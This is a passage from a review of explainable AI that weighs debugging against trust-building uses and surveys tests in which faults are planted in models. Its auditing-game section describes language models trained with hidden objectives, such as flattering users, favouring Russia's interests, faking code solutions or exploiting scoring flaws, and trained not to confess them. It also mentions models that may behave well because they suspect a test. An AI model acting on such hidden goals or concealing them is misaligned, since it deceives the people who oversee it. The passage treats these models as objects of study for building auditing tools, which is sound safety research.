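The three schemes agree about the two readers at the ends but differ, or have gaps, in between. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* puts some of the people in between, auditors and compliance officers, in a separate role called *validators*, and describes them as having moderate knowledge of both the technology and the field of use. It also objects to "society" as an audience, since everyone belongs to it, and points out that one person can have several roles. A developer who audits a model is a validator during the audit. Whether an explanation is BLUE or RED therefore depends more on what the reader is trying to do with it than on the reader's job title.

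### The reviews behind the claim of neglect

Biecek and Samek base their claim that RED XAI is under-explored on their reading of eleven review papers, which they describe as highly cited reviews from the previous year found through Google Scholar. They don't give their search terms, a citation threshold, or the number of reviews they excluded. Six of the eleven deal mainly with trust, users' rights or the needs of people without technical training. Three deal with how to evaluate explanations, and at least one of those covers debugging as well as trust. Biecek and Samek count only two as RED, one on medical imaging and one on improving models.

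A different search could have found more reviews like those two. The selection also includes a review of explanations in education, where debugging is unlikely to be the main concern. Still, the list is reasonable evidence that a newcomer who read the popular reviews of 2023 would have learned much more about trust than about finding faults.

It is much weaker evidence about research, because a review's theme can differ from what the researchers it covers did. Biecek and Samek open their paper with a remark by the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who says that an interpretability paper picked at random will allude to trust, fairness or insight, but that the work itself will be hard to connect with any of them. If he is right, anyone who classifies papers by their stated motives will overestimate how much research is BLUE.

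Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. According to its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to test whether explanations were faithful, which is the main RED requirement, and 76% claimed to demonstrate a concrete benefit. The question about benefits gave debugging a model, improving its performance and identifying spurious correlations as examples. Only 11% of the papers claimed to include a study with people.

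The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22. The answers record only what a paper claims, so a paper that claims to improve debugging counts even if its evidence is poor. Faithfulness also matters for BLUE explanations. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the research community has little interest in RED problems. At these conferences, work on explanations for lay readers seems to be less common than work on RED problems.

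### Who reads explanations in companies

Papers don't show how explanations are used at work. The best-known study of this, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), is now old. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations, and divided them into people who did not yet use explanation tools and people whose organisations did.

The first group was about twenty data scientists in technology and finance. Fiddler Labs, a start-up that makes explanation tools, led these interviews and asked about the difficulties of building and running models. Most of the data scientists struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and some hoped that explanations would help "narrow down where things are broken". Several worried that a model would fail after release because the incoming data had changed. Others had BLUE needs, such as answering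 customers' complaints or explaining insurance or lending decisions. In banks, explanations were also meant to help with the internal audits that regulators require.

The second group, of about thirty people from some twenty organisations, described explanations already in use. Most went to the engineers who had built the model and wanted to debug it, and domain experts were the next most common audience. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples. Engineers read the explanations in five of them, including a smile detector and a model for access to Medicare, while loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators read them in the other three. The explanation did not go to the customer or patient in any of the eight.

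They had chosen to study explanations of single predictions because these are usually the most relevant kind for end users. That choice should, if anything, have made end users look more important, which makes the finding more convincing. The sample is a greater worry. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry. About half of the interviewees in this group were research scientists or engineers, who would know most about their own uses of explanations, and some were professors describing their consulting work. The paper also doesn't give the total number of deployments, so it is unclear how large the majority was.

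The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations from end users. Organisations usually treated the judgement of domain experts as the correct explanation, and the computed explanations often differed from it, sometimes because the model had learned a spurious correlation. Engineers want to see such mismatches, but companies hesitate to show them to customers. Some explanations also took too long to compute while a customer waited, realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and some explanations could reveal private data.

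### Newer interviews and a survey

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, found a different emphasis among people who work with language models and other text systems. They approached 94 experts and interviewed 15, ten in industry and five at universities. Their summary lists justification as a motive for 13 of the 15 and debugging for only four, although elsewhere they mention debugging in connection with three more. Some interviewees had clients, such as doctors and patients, who were afraid of models that gave no reasons. One wanted explanations to "reassure the clients".

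This contradicts the 2020 study less than it seems to, because the two studies asked different questions. Bhatt and colleagues asked who read the explanations an organisation had deployed, while Dhaini and colleagues asked why people wanted explanations at all. An engineer may install SHAP because a client demands transparency and then be the only person who looks at the scores. The interviews give some support to this. Eleven of the 15 interviewees said the methods they used did not meet their goals, and one difficulty was that an explanation could be clear to the engineer but make no sense to the client.

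Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used post hoc explanations in a recent project. They allowed several answers to each question:

| Question | Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Who was the explanation for? | Machine learning researchers and practitioners | 21 |
| | Domain experts | 17 |
| | Non-experts | 10 |
| What was it for? | Finding patterns in data | 20 |
| | Enhancing trust | 20 |
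| | Debugging and improving the model | 18 |
| | Complying with regulations | 3 |

Technical readers are again the most common audience, but RED and BLUE goals are about equally common, and at least six respondents must have had both patterns and trust as goals. Half of the 34 respondents had projects for domain experts, the readers whom the colour scheme handles worst. Twenty-four respondents worked at universities and only six in industry, so the survey mostly describes academic projects.

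Nine other people had used only models they could read directly. Seven of them had domain experts in mind, and all nine said the model had helped them significantly or moderately. That fits Rudin's argument for simple models, but it is weak evidence because the group was small and its members had chosen such models and volunteered for the survey.

*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent interviews, with 15 engineers, data scientists and product managers at nine news organisations, including the BBC, the *Los Angeles Times* and *Der Spiegel*. The interviewees build the systems that choose which articles a reader sees next, and seven of the nine organisations personalise at least some of those choices. The researchers note that studies of explanations for recommendations concentrate on the end user, such as a reader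 who wants to know why an article appeared. They asked whether engineers could use explanations too.

No organisation said it used explanation algorithms for any purpose. One product manager thought the engineers there "probably use everything" for debugging, but didn't know. When recommendations went wrong, people mostly checked by hand, either looking at what the system had shown a few users or comparing one user's history with those of similar users. One team converted all its scores to a scale from 0 to 1 so that colleagues could tell a high score from a low one.

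Three organisations had built internal dashboards for their editors. At one of them, the system had linked an article about arson attacks at a New York synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day, apparently because both concerned Jewish people. The editors told the data team that the pairing might be inappropriate. This is RED work by purpose, since the editors inspected the system's output and found a fault. They were not technical experts, but they needed only a clear view of the recommendations and their own judgement.

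Explanations for the public were a lower priority. Some interviewees were open to adding a line such as "because you read" above a recommendation, and one organisation already showed readers generic reasons. Others doubted that readers wanted more explanation. One engineer said that only one person, a student, had asked about their recommender in the first year after its launch. Two organisations had no plans to explain recommendations to readers, one of them because it didn't personalise and saw little to explain.

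Kareem and colleagues see their results as consistent with Bhatt and colleagues' finding that explanation is mainly an internal matter. The purpose was the same in both studies, but the methods differed. In 2020, engineers at large technology companies and similar organisations used Shapley values to debug their models, while the news engineers debugged theirs without such tools. Seven of the nine news teams had ten people or fewer, and many interviewees were more worried about old infrastructure and missing data. Kareem and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, so people interested in the subject may be overrepresented in their sample. If so, explanation tools may be even rarer in other newsrooms.

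### Do reviewers demand user studies?

Biecek and Samek think this demand makes tools for expert developers hard to publish. They cite two papers as examples of such tools, both co-written by Samek, although one was published in the journal *Information Fusion*. The complaint may fairly describe their own experience, but they give no count of reviews to support it.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) measured how often papers on explainable AI report studies with people, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people. Three researchers read all 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest, or 0.7% of the original 18,254,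 reported some kind of human study.

The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search that produced the 253 matched only abstracts in which a word such as "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". It would miss an abstract that mentions "a user study with 200 participants", because "study", "survey" and "participants" were not among the terms, and one that mentions "interviews with users", because the words are in the wrong order. It would also miss any study described only in the body of the paper.

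Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten studies, the share would rise only to 7%. But Moshkovitz and colleagues counted 11% at the three machine learning conferences, and Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers in which about one in five evaluated explanations with users. Those papers came from leading conferences, where the rate may differ from the rate in Scopus as a whole, but the 0.7% is still best read as a minimum.

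The total also includes papers that Biecek and Samek would excuse from needing a user study. Suh and colleagues accept that a scientist who uses explanations to discover something may not need one, since other experts can check the discovery, but they think such papers are a small minority. They don't make a separate category for debugging tools, so a new tool for engineers counts as untested without a user study, even if its inventors showed by other means that it finds faults.

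Even after all these corrections, about nine in ten explainability papers at the three conferences got in without a user study, so if reviewers ask for one, they evidently don't insist. This doesn't fully refute the complaint, because the counts leave out papers that reviewers rejected for lack of a study and methods that researchers never submitted. ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of many rejected papers, so someone could check how often reviewers demand a user study and whether that decides the outcome.

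Suh and colleagues found that many of the 128 papers studied the wrong participants, as Biecek and Samek had warned. These papers recruited college students although the tool was for pilots, doctors or security experts. Thirteen of the 128 didn't report how many people took part. Some researchers simply asked participants whether the explanation was explainable, or compared it with an alternative that contained obvious mistakes. More studies like these would do little to help lay users or engineers.

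### What papers leave out and what practice leaves out

Moshkovitz and colleagues' two surveys allow a rough comparison between the methods researchers write about and the methods people use. *Concept-based explanations*, which here include sparse autoencoders, describe a model in terms of recognisable ideas, such as stripes or wheels, instead of single inputs.

| Method | Share of the 617 papers | Share of the 34 users |
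|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 18% | 71% |
| Concept-based explanations | 31% | 29% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 12% |

The columns don't measure exactly the same thing, since a paper counts only if the method is its main subject, while a respondent could name several methods. Even so, the gap for attribution is large. Attribution is an old idea for this field, and 77% of the papers present a new method as their main contribution. An engineer who finds a data error with ordinary SHAP scores has done useful work, but these conferences would publish little of it. Debugging can therefore be routine in companies and nearly absent from the literature even if nobody keeps it secret. Secrecy probably plays some part, as Biecek and Samek suspect. But people at about twenty organisations described their explanation tools to Bhatt and colleagues, though some asked to remain anonymous.

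Counts of explanation methods also leave out work that doesn't look like research, such as the news engineers' spot checks and dashboards, although it serves the purpose for which Biecek and Samek want RED XAI. Thirteen of the 34 survey respondents had trouble fitting explanation methods into their existing work, and another attribution method won't solve that problem.

Researchers also study kinds of explanation that are little used in practice. They have studied explanations for people who receive recommendations for decades, but most of the nine news organisations showed their readers none. None of Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees had deployed a method that explains a model as a whole, though some studied such methods in research. In the later survey, four of the 34 respondents used mechanistic interpretability. Many respondents were academics, so the share in ordinary companies is probably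 lower.

Biecek and Samek's claim holds for the popular reviews of 2023, but not for machine learning research in general, where faithfulness and debugging are common themes. BLUE XAI is neglected in a different way, because many authors invoke trust but few test their explanations on the people who are meant to trust them. For RED XAI, there is little evidence that the methods work for the developers who use them. Twenty-six of the 34 respondents said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately, yet 15 didn't know how to check an explanation's quality and eight had never checked whether theirs were correct. Their satisfaction doesn't establish that the explanations revealed real faults, which can only be tested on a model whose faults are already known.

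## Tests with planted faults: do explanations help find them?

Researchers deliberately build a flaw into a model and check that the model really has it. Then they count how often people or programs using an explanation tool identify the flaw. A comparison group does the same job with something simpler, such as the model's predictions alone. If both groups do equally well, the explanations didn't help.

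A good test also includes sound models, because a tool that makes every model look faulty would get a perfect score on the faulty ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 testers reject the invented lender's model after someone has made it depend on postcode. That result is good evidence for the tool if only five of them also reject the undamaged model, but almost none if 75 do.

### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe the best-known of these tests in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They "trained this bad classifier intentionally" to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. People often retell this test as a discovery, as if the neural network had seemed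 able to tell the animals apart until an explanation showed that it was relying on snow.

The study tested whether people would notice the planted fault. The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, which picked out the parts of each picture that most influenced the prediction, and answered the same questions.

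| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no control group. Some students might have thought of snow just from looking at the pictures a second time, particularly since both mistakes pointed to it. The students never saw a classifier that worked properly, so LIME might have lowered their trust in one of those too. Even a specialist paper, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), cites the study as a case of LIME showing a network's reliance on snow without mentioning that the reliance was deliberate.

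*LIMEtree* (2020) raises a separate concern about using LIME to find faults like the reliance on snow. LIME covers parts of a picture and records how the prediction changes, and the result can depend on the colour of the cover. Snow covered with its own average colour still looks like snow, so the prediction may hardly change, and the wrong cover could hide a similar fault. The network in the *LIMEtree* experiments distinguished breeds such as Siberian husky and chihuahua, so this is no reason to doubt that the wolf classifier used snow.

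Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people on a fault that they had not planted. They trained a classifier to sort old newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism, and it learned from authors' names and message headers, which are no use anywhere else. It got 94.0% of the test messages right, while a second classifier, trained on messages with many of these cues removed, got 88.6%. On websites about the two subjects, the first classifier got 57.3% right and the second got 69.0%. Crowd workers who saw explanations of both classifiers side by side were good at choosing the one that did better on the websites, and simpler explanations than LIME's also worked well.

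In another experiment, crowd workers improved the worse classifier by deleting words that looked irrelevant. Three rounds took just under eleven minutes in total. The workers were lay people doing a RED job, which they could do because anyone can see that a stranger's name has nothing to do with religion. It is much harder to judge whether a postcode belongs in a credit model.

### Cues that nobody has mentioned

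The husky pictures contained a hint, but a developer may not have one. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a tag one hospital prints on its images. They tested whether explanations would alert someone in her position.

They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and pictures of dogs, and gave one class in each set a cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned to rely on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if it then assigned more than 85% of those pictures to the cue's class, and as sound if the share stayed below 10% for every cue and class.

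The researchers then compared saliency maps, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. The ideal map for a faulty network would mark only the tag. On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty network's gradient maps had a similarity of 0.65 to this ideal. The sound network ignored the tag, but its maps still scored 0.56. On the dog pictures, the sound network scored higher than the faulty one, with 0.76 against 0.71. An engineer who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't conclude that the network uses it.

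The engineer has even less evidence if her X-rays happen not to contain the tag. On such images, the gradient maps from the faulty and sound networks had a similarity of only 0.37, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. Although the maps differed, Adebayo and colleagues conclude that they would not reveal the fault. That is probably right for the engineer, who has no sound network to compare hers with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. It also compares explanations from faulty and sound models, so it is better evidence about whether the explanations contain the information than about whether she would notice it.

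The maps were unreliable for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. A blur has no outline for a map to highlight.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

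| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants had no warning, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, which suggests doubt but not rejection. The training pictures lowered the sound model's rating just as much. Only participants who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. These scores cover only concepts chosen in advance, such as "stripes".

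Explanations can therefore help a developer confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, for example that the model relies on postcodes. But Biecek and Samek want explanations most for developers who don't know what they are looking for, and the results for those developers are discouraging.

### Triggers in an image classifier

A map of one picture can't reveal a cue that the picture doesn't contain. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, studied this problem with *trojans*, which are planted links between a trigger and a wrong answer. They put 12 trojans into a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. Four triggers were small images pasted into the picture, such as a smiley. Four were styles that covered the whole picture, such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network more likely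 to answer "cicada". The network's accuracy on normal pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so its test score would have given little reason to suspect a fault.

They gave 16 attribution methods an advantage by running them on pictures that contained the pasted images, and measured how well each method's map marked their location. For comparison, they used an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture after another and records how the prediction changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods were somewhat better than it on average. The remaining ten, including layer-wise relevance propagation and two versions of SHAP, were not.

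*Feature synthesis* tools generate images that push the network towards a chosen answer, and a person looks for what the images have in common. The tools don't need a picture with the trigger in it. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two new ones on 1,000 people, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of one tool, and the tenth saw everything. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. No single tool got people above 50% correct, and none helped much with the styles. The group that saw everything did best, but its lead was small enough to be chance.

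A real search would be harder, because a developer wouldn't be given eight options that include the right one, and the researchers already knew which of the 1,000 classes each trigger led to. Casper and colleagues also point out that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, which may make them easier to find than real bugs. But they don't regard failure on 12 trojans as strong evidence that a tool is useless.

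### An auditor that asks its own questions

Since then, language models have done much of the searching. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used records from an international trial with 19,435 stroke patients to train eight models to predict who would die, or who would either die or be dependent on others, within six months. They then made three flawed copies of each model. One copy underestimated the risk for a group of patients, one reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and one had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

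To plant a flaw, they added a term to the model's output:

$$f'(x)=f(x)+\delta(x)$$

Here *f(x)* is the original model's output for patient *x*, expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a risk *p*. The value of *δ* is −1 for the underestimated group and 0 for everyone else. A patient in that group whose risk should be 50% gets a prediction of about 27%, so these were large errors.

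GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited all 32 models three times each. It could only enter invented patients, read the predictions and run calculations on them, and it wasn't told which models had flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects.

This is far better than the results for image networks, but the task was easier because a table has named columns and the instructions to GPT-6 Astra listed the three kinds of problem to look for. A conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote with those three kinds in mind found all 24 flaws. Nobody has yet shown how well GPT-6 Astra would do without the list.

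False alarms were a bigger problem than missed flaws. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems, and of the 1,089 that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failures described something that was in the model but too small to pass, typically a step in a model built from decision trees. In 15% of the checkable reports, the program couldn't find what was described in the model at all.

When GPT-6 Astra found a planted flaw, it nearly always put the flaw at the top of its list. But that doesn't help a hospital find out whether its model has a serious flaw, because GPT-6 Astra also listed problems in 21 of the 24 runs on sound models. The top item passed the check in only six of these runs, and in 11 the program found no trace of it. Liu and Yang therefore suggest that the language model should propose problems and a program should test each one before a person reads it.

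The audits also show that a faithful explanation can be hard to read. GPT-6 Astra wrote a formula to imitate each model. On average, these formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 95.9% for simpler formulas of the kind an analyst might use. But they typically had 128 terms, while the simpler ones had 42. No doctor could understand a 128-term formula at a glance, though a developer can test it with a program.

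Faithful explanations were also not enough to learn something new about patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the sound models, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. An accurate description of a model includes the noise it has learned. After Liu and Yang discarded relationships that the training data didn't support, 33% of the rest held, about the same as the 30% from a simple statistical search.

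### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, a red team trains a hidden objective or habit into a language model, and blue teams investigate the model without knowing what was planted. The team names come from security. Their colours are the reverse of Biecek and Samek's, because the blue teams do the questioning that Biecek and Samek call RED.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025, with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent play it instead. The agent could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It solved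 the game in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

*AuditBench* turns the game into a benchmark with 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess. They gave an AI agent ordinary chat access, one extra tool and ten guesses, and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

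With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%, and none of them used the model's internals. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collect the answers. Tools that read or altered the model's activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four points on models trained more strongly not to confess. One method meant to steer the model towards honesty made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

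A tool could reveal the right clue and still not help the agent using it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. For the model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder pointed to components related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent saw this but asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. In other cases it ignored a useful tool. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model, and a stronger one might do better. Still, the gap is a reason to test RED explanations on the people or programs that will use them. Biecek and Samek at first thought such tests mostly unnecessary.

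Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose measuring repairs instead of guesses. Their benchmark, EvalXRL, is for systems that learn by trial and error from a reward. A coding agent would receive an explanation method and a broken system, such as a cooling controller whose temperature sensor reads 5°C too high, and would be scored on how well the system works after the repair. For comparison, one agent would get no explanation method and another a description of the fault. EvalXRL is only a design so far, but Rachum and colleagues mention an encouraging earlier study in which Olson and colleagues hid the position of the player's ship from a program that played *Space Invaders*. Counterfactual pictures of the game raised the share of non-experts who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%.

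### When the model explains itself

A language model can also simply be asked why it did something. If it answers truthfully, an auditor may solve the game with an interpretability tool that contributed nothing. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the *elicitation confounder*, and they put a limit on what a tool can add:

$$0\le \mathrm{Acc}(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

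The auditor has to predict the model's answer *Y* to a new input *X*. *D* is a set of earlier inputs and answers, *V* is the model's stated reason, and *W* is the tool's output. *Acc* is the best accuracy anyone could reach with the items in brackets. On the right, *I* measures how much information *W* adds about *Y* beyond what *D*, *V* and *X* already provide. If the stated reason fully describes the model's rule, *I* is zero and even a perfect tool can't improve the prediction.

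Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to state their true rule, a third learned to state a false one, and the rest had no training in giving reasons. Another language model received ten of a small model's decisions, with or without extra help, and predicted the others. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

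| Help in addition to ten decisions | No training in reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

A truthful reason from the model helped most, and a false one was slightly worse than none. Relevance patching, a gradient-based attribution method, added four to six points regardless of the model's account of itself. Plain gradients added about three. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the other internal methods made little difference or hurt slightly. When the rule used four fields, every method performed close to chance.

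The researchers also examined why the methods differed. With relevance patching, more than half of the variation in scores depended on whether the rule used a field. With one of the unsuccessful methods, almost half depended on which field it was, and only about 2% on whether the rule used it. Such a method shows that the input mentions a car's colour, which the auditor can see anyway, but not whether the rule uses the colour.

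This is more favourable to attribution than the trojan tests, and it concerns the kind of method that most practitioners in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey used. However, the models had only ten clearly labelled fields as input, whereas a saliency map has to pick out a tag among tens of thousands of pixels.

### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults can be easier to find than natural ones because training a language model on one narrow habit leaves traces in its activations. If a model has been trained to hide a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural mistake is often in the conversation itself, so the active concepts don't look out of place.

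*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test explanations of natural behaviour. An AI agent reads a model's replies, many of them to real users' prompts, and picks out something odd. It then tries different edits to the prompt to find the cause. In one case, when explaining a piece of code, Google's Gemma model gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 replies. The code called its two parameters "max" and "min", although the result could be higher than "max". With the parameters renamed "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 replies.

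Each such experiment supplies a question with a known answer, such as whether new parameter names would change the reply. Karvonen and colleagues put these questions to a second language model, which saw the conversation either alone or with one of three tools for reading activations. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but here none improved the predictions for either of the models under study, even with second models from three companies. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature in question and the behaviour, but almost never said that one caused the other. One tool's output said so explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

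The result is limited by which tools and behaviours were tested. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change activations, because using one would come close to running the experiment. They also kept only behaviours with a cause that someone could isolate by editing the prompt. For those behaviours, the edit is a better RED explanation than anything the tools produced, and a complete investigation costs a dollar or two. A tool that reads activations would be most valuable where no such edit exists, for instance to find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. However, nobody can score the tools on such cases, because the correct answer is unknown.

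Finding planted faults is therefore weak evidence that a tool will find natural ones. Zhong and colleagues argue that failure is more informative, since a tool that can't recover a simple planted rule is unlikely to work in a real audit. This holds only if the planted fault is easier to find than the natural one in every respect. A developer may have no pictures containing a trojan's trigger but thousands containing a hospital tag, so a method that misses the trojan could still expose the tag.

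Tests with planted faults also can't measure what share of a model's natural faults an auditor would find, because no one has a complete list of those faults. The models in *AuditBench* kept whatever quirks they had before the researchers added new ones. An agent that reported one of the old quirks would have found something real, but the benchmark would have marked it wrong.

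## Case reports: explanations used to inspect real models

Investigators also use explanations on models in which nobody has planted a fault. They have no known fault to check against, so they need another way to confirm what an explanation suggests. If a heat map highlights a suspicious detail, they can remove the detail and see whether the prediction changes. If one part of the model seems to cause the problem, they can alter that part. Some published inspections include such tests, but others rely mostly on the explanation.

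### The horse classifier

The Clever Hans effect in AI is named after Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small, unintentional changes in his handler's expression and posture.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case. It compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of a picture. They recognised horses almost equally well. The network scored 81.6 out of 100 and the older classifier scored 80.5.

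Layer-wise relevance propagation produced heat maps that highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but the bottom left corner for the older classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag in that corner. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network was almost unaffected. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier labelled the picture "horse".

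These edits show that the tag could decide the classifier's answer, but not how much of its score of 80.5 depended on the tag, because four-fifths of the horse pictures had none. Many of those untagged pictures came from riding competitions, where the classifier relied on the hurdles. To measure the tag's overall effect, someone would have to remove every tag and test the classifier again.

The tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. This is some evidence that observing a model isn't enough to analyse it, though not the clear evidence that Lapuschkin and colleagues take it to be. The heat maps gave people a reason to look at the corners of the horse pictures, but anyone who looked through the pictures could have seen the tags, and covering the corners would have shown that the classifier relied on them.

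In *Model Science*, Biecek and Samek present this case and the husky test as examples of a model that was right for the wrong reason. They don't mention that the husky classifier's fault was deliberate. The horse classifier supports their argument much better, because nobody intended its fault and the researchers confirmed it with edits.

### Sorting the heat maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, an example of the automatic grouping that Biecek and Samek recommend. SpRAy computes a heat map for every picture of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size, and groups those that look alike. The grouping also produces an ordered list of numbers called eigenvalues. A large jump between two neighbouring eigenvalues indicates clearly separate groups, which a person then inspects.

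SpRAy found four groups among the older classifier's horse pictures. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two both involved the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones.

SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network, which had seemed the more reliable of the two. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty strips at the edges by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures these strips were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use them as a sign of an aeroplane. When the researchers filled the strips differently, the network's output changed considerably.

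The researchers had already looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the aeroplane fault. They had caused it themselves, weren't looking for it, and found it only after SpRAy had sorted the maps. This makes the aeroplane case better evidence than the more famous horse case that explanations can be used for exploration. It is still a single success, and it doesn't show how many faults SpRAy would miss.

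### Models that learn without labels

Many developers start from a model that has already learned, without labels, to turn each picture into a list of numbers, where similar pictures should get similar numbers. They then train a small classifier on those numbers, which takes far fewer labelled examples. A fault in the original model can pass into every classifier built on it. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* calls such models a "single point of failure".

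In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such faults using BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation that shows which pairs of regions in two pictures make the model treat the pictures as similar. The journal version appeared as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

They used one of their models, PubMedCLIP, which is for medical images, to build a Covid-19 classifier from two sets of chest X-rays. The first came from the US National Institutes of Health and predated the pandemic. The second was a newer GitHub collection of X-rays from patients with and without Covid-19. The classifier was 88.6% accurate overall and made no mistakes on the older set. But it wrongly reported Covid-19 in 40% of the GitHub test images from patients who didn't have it, or ten of only 25.

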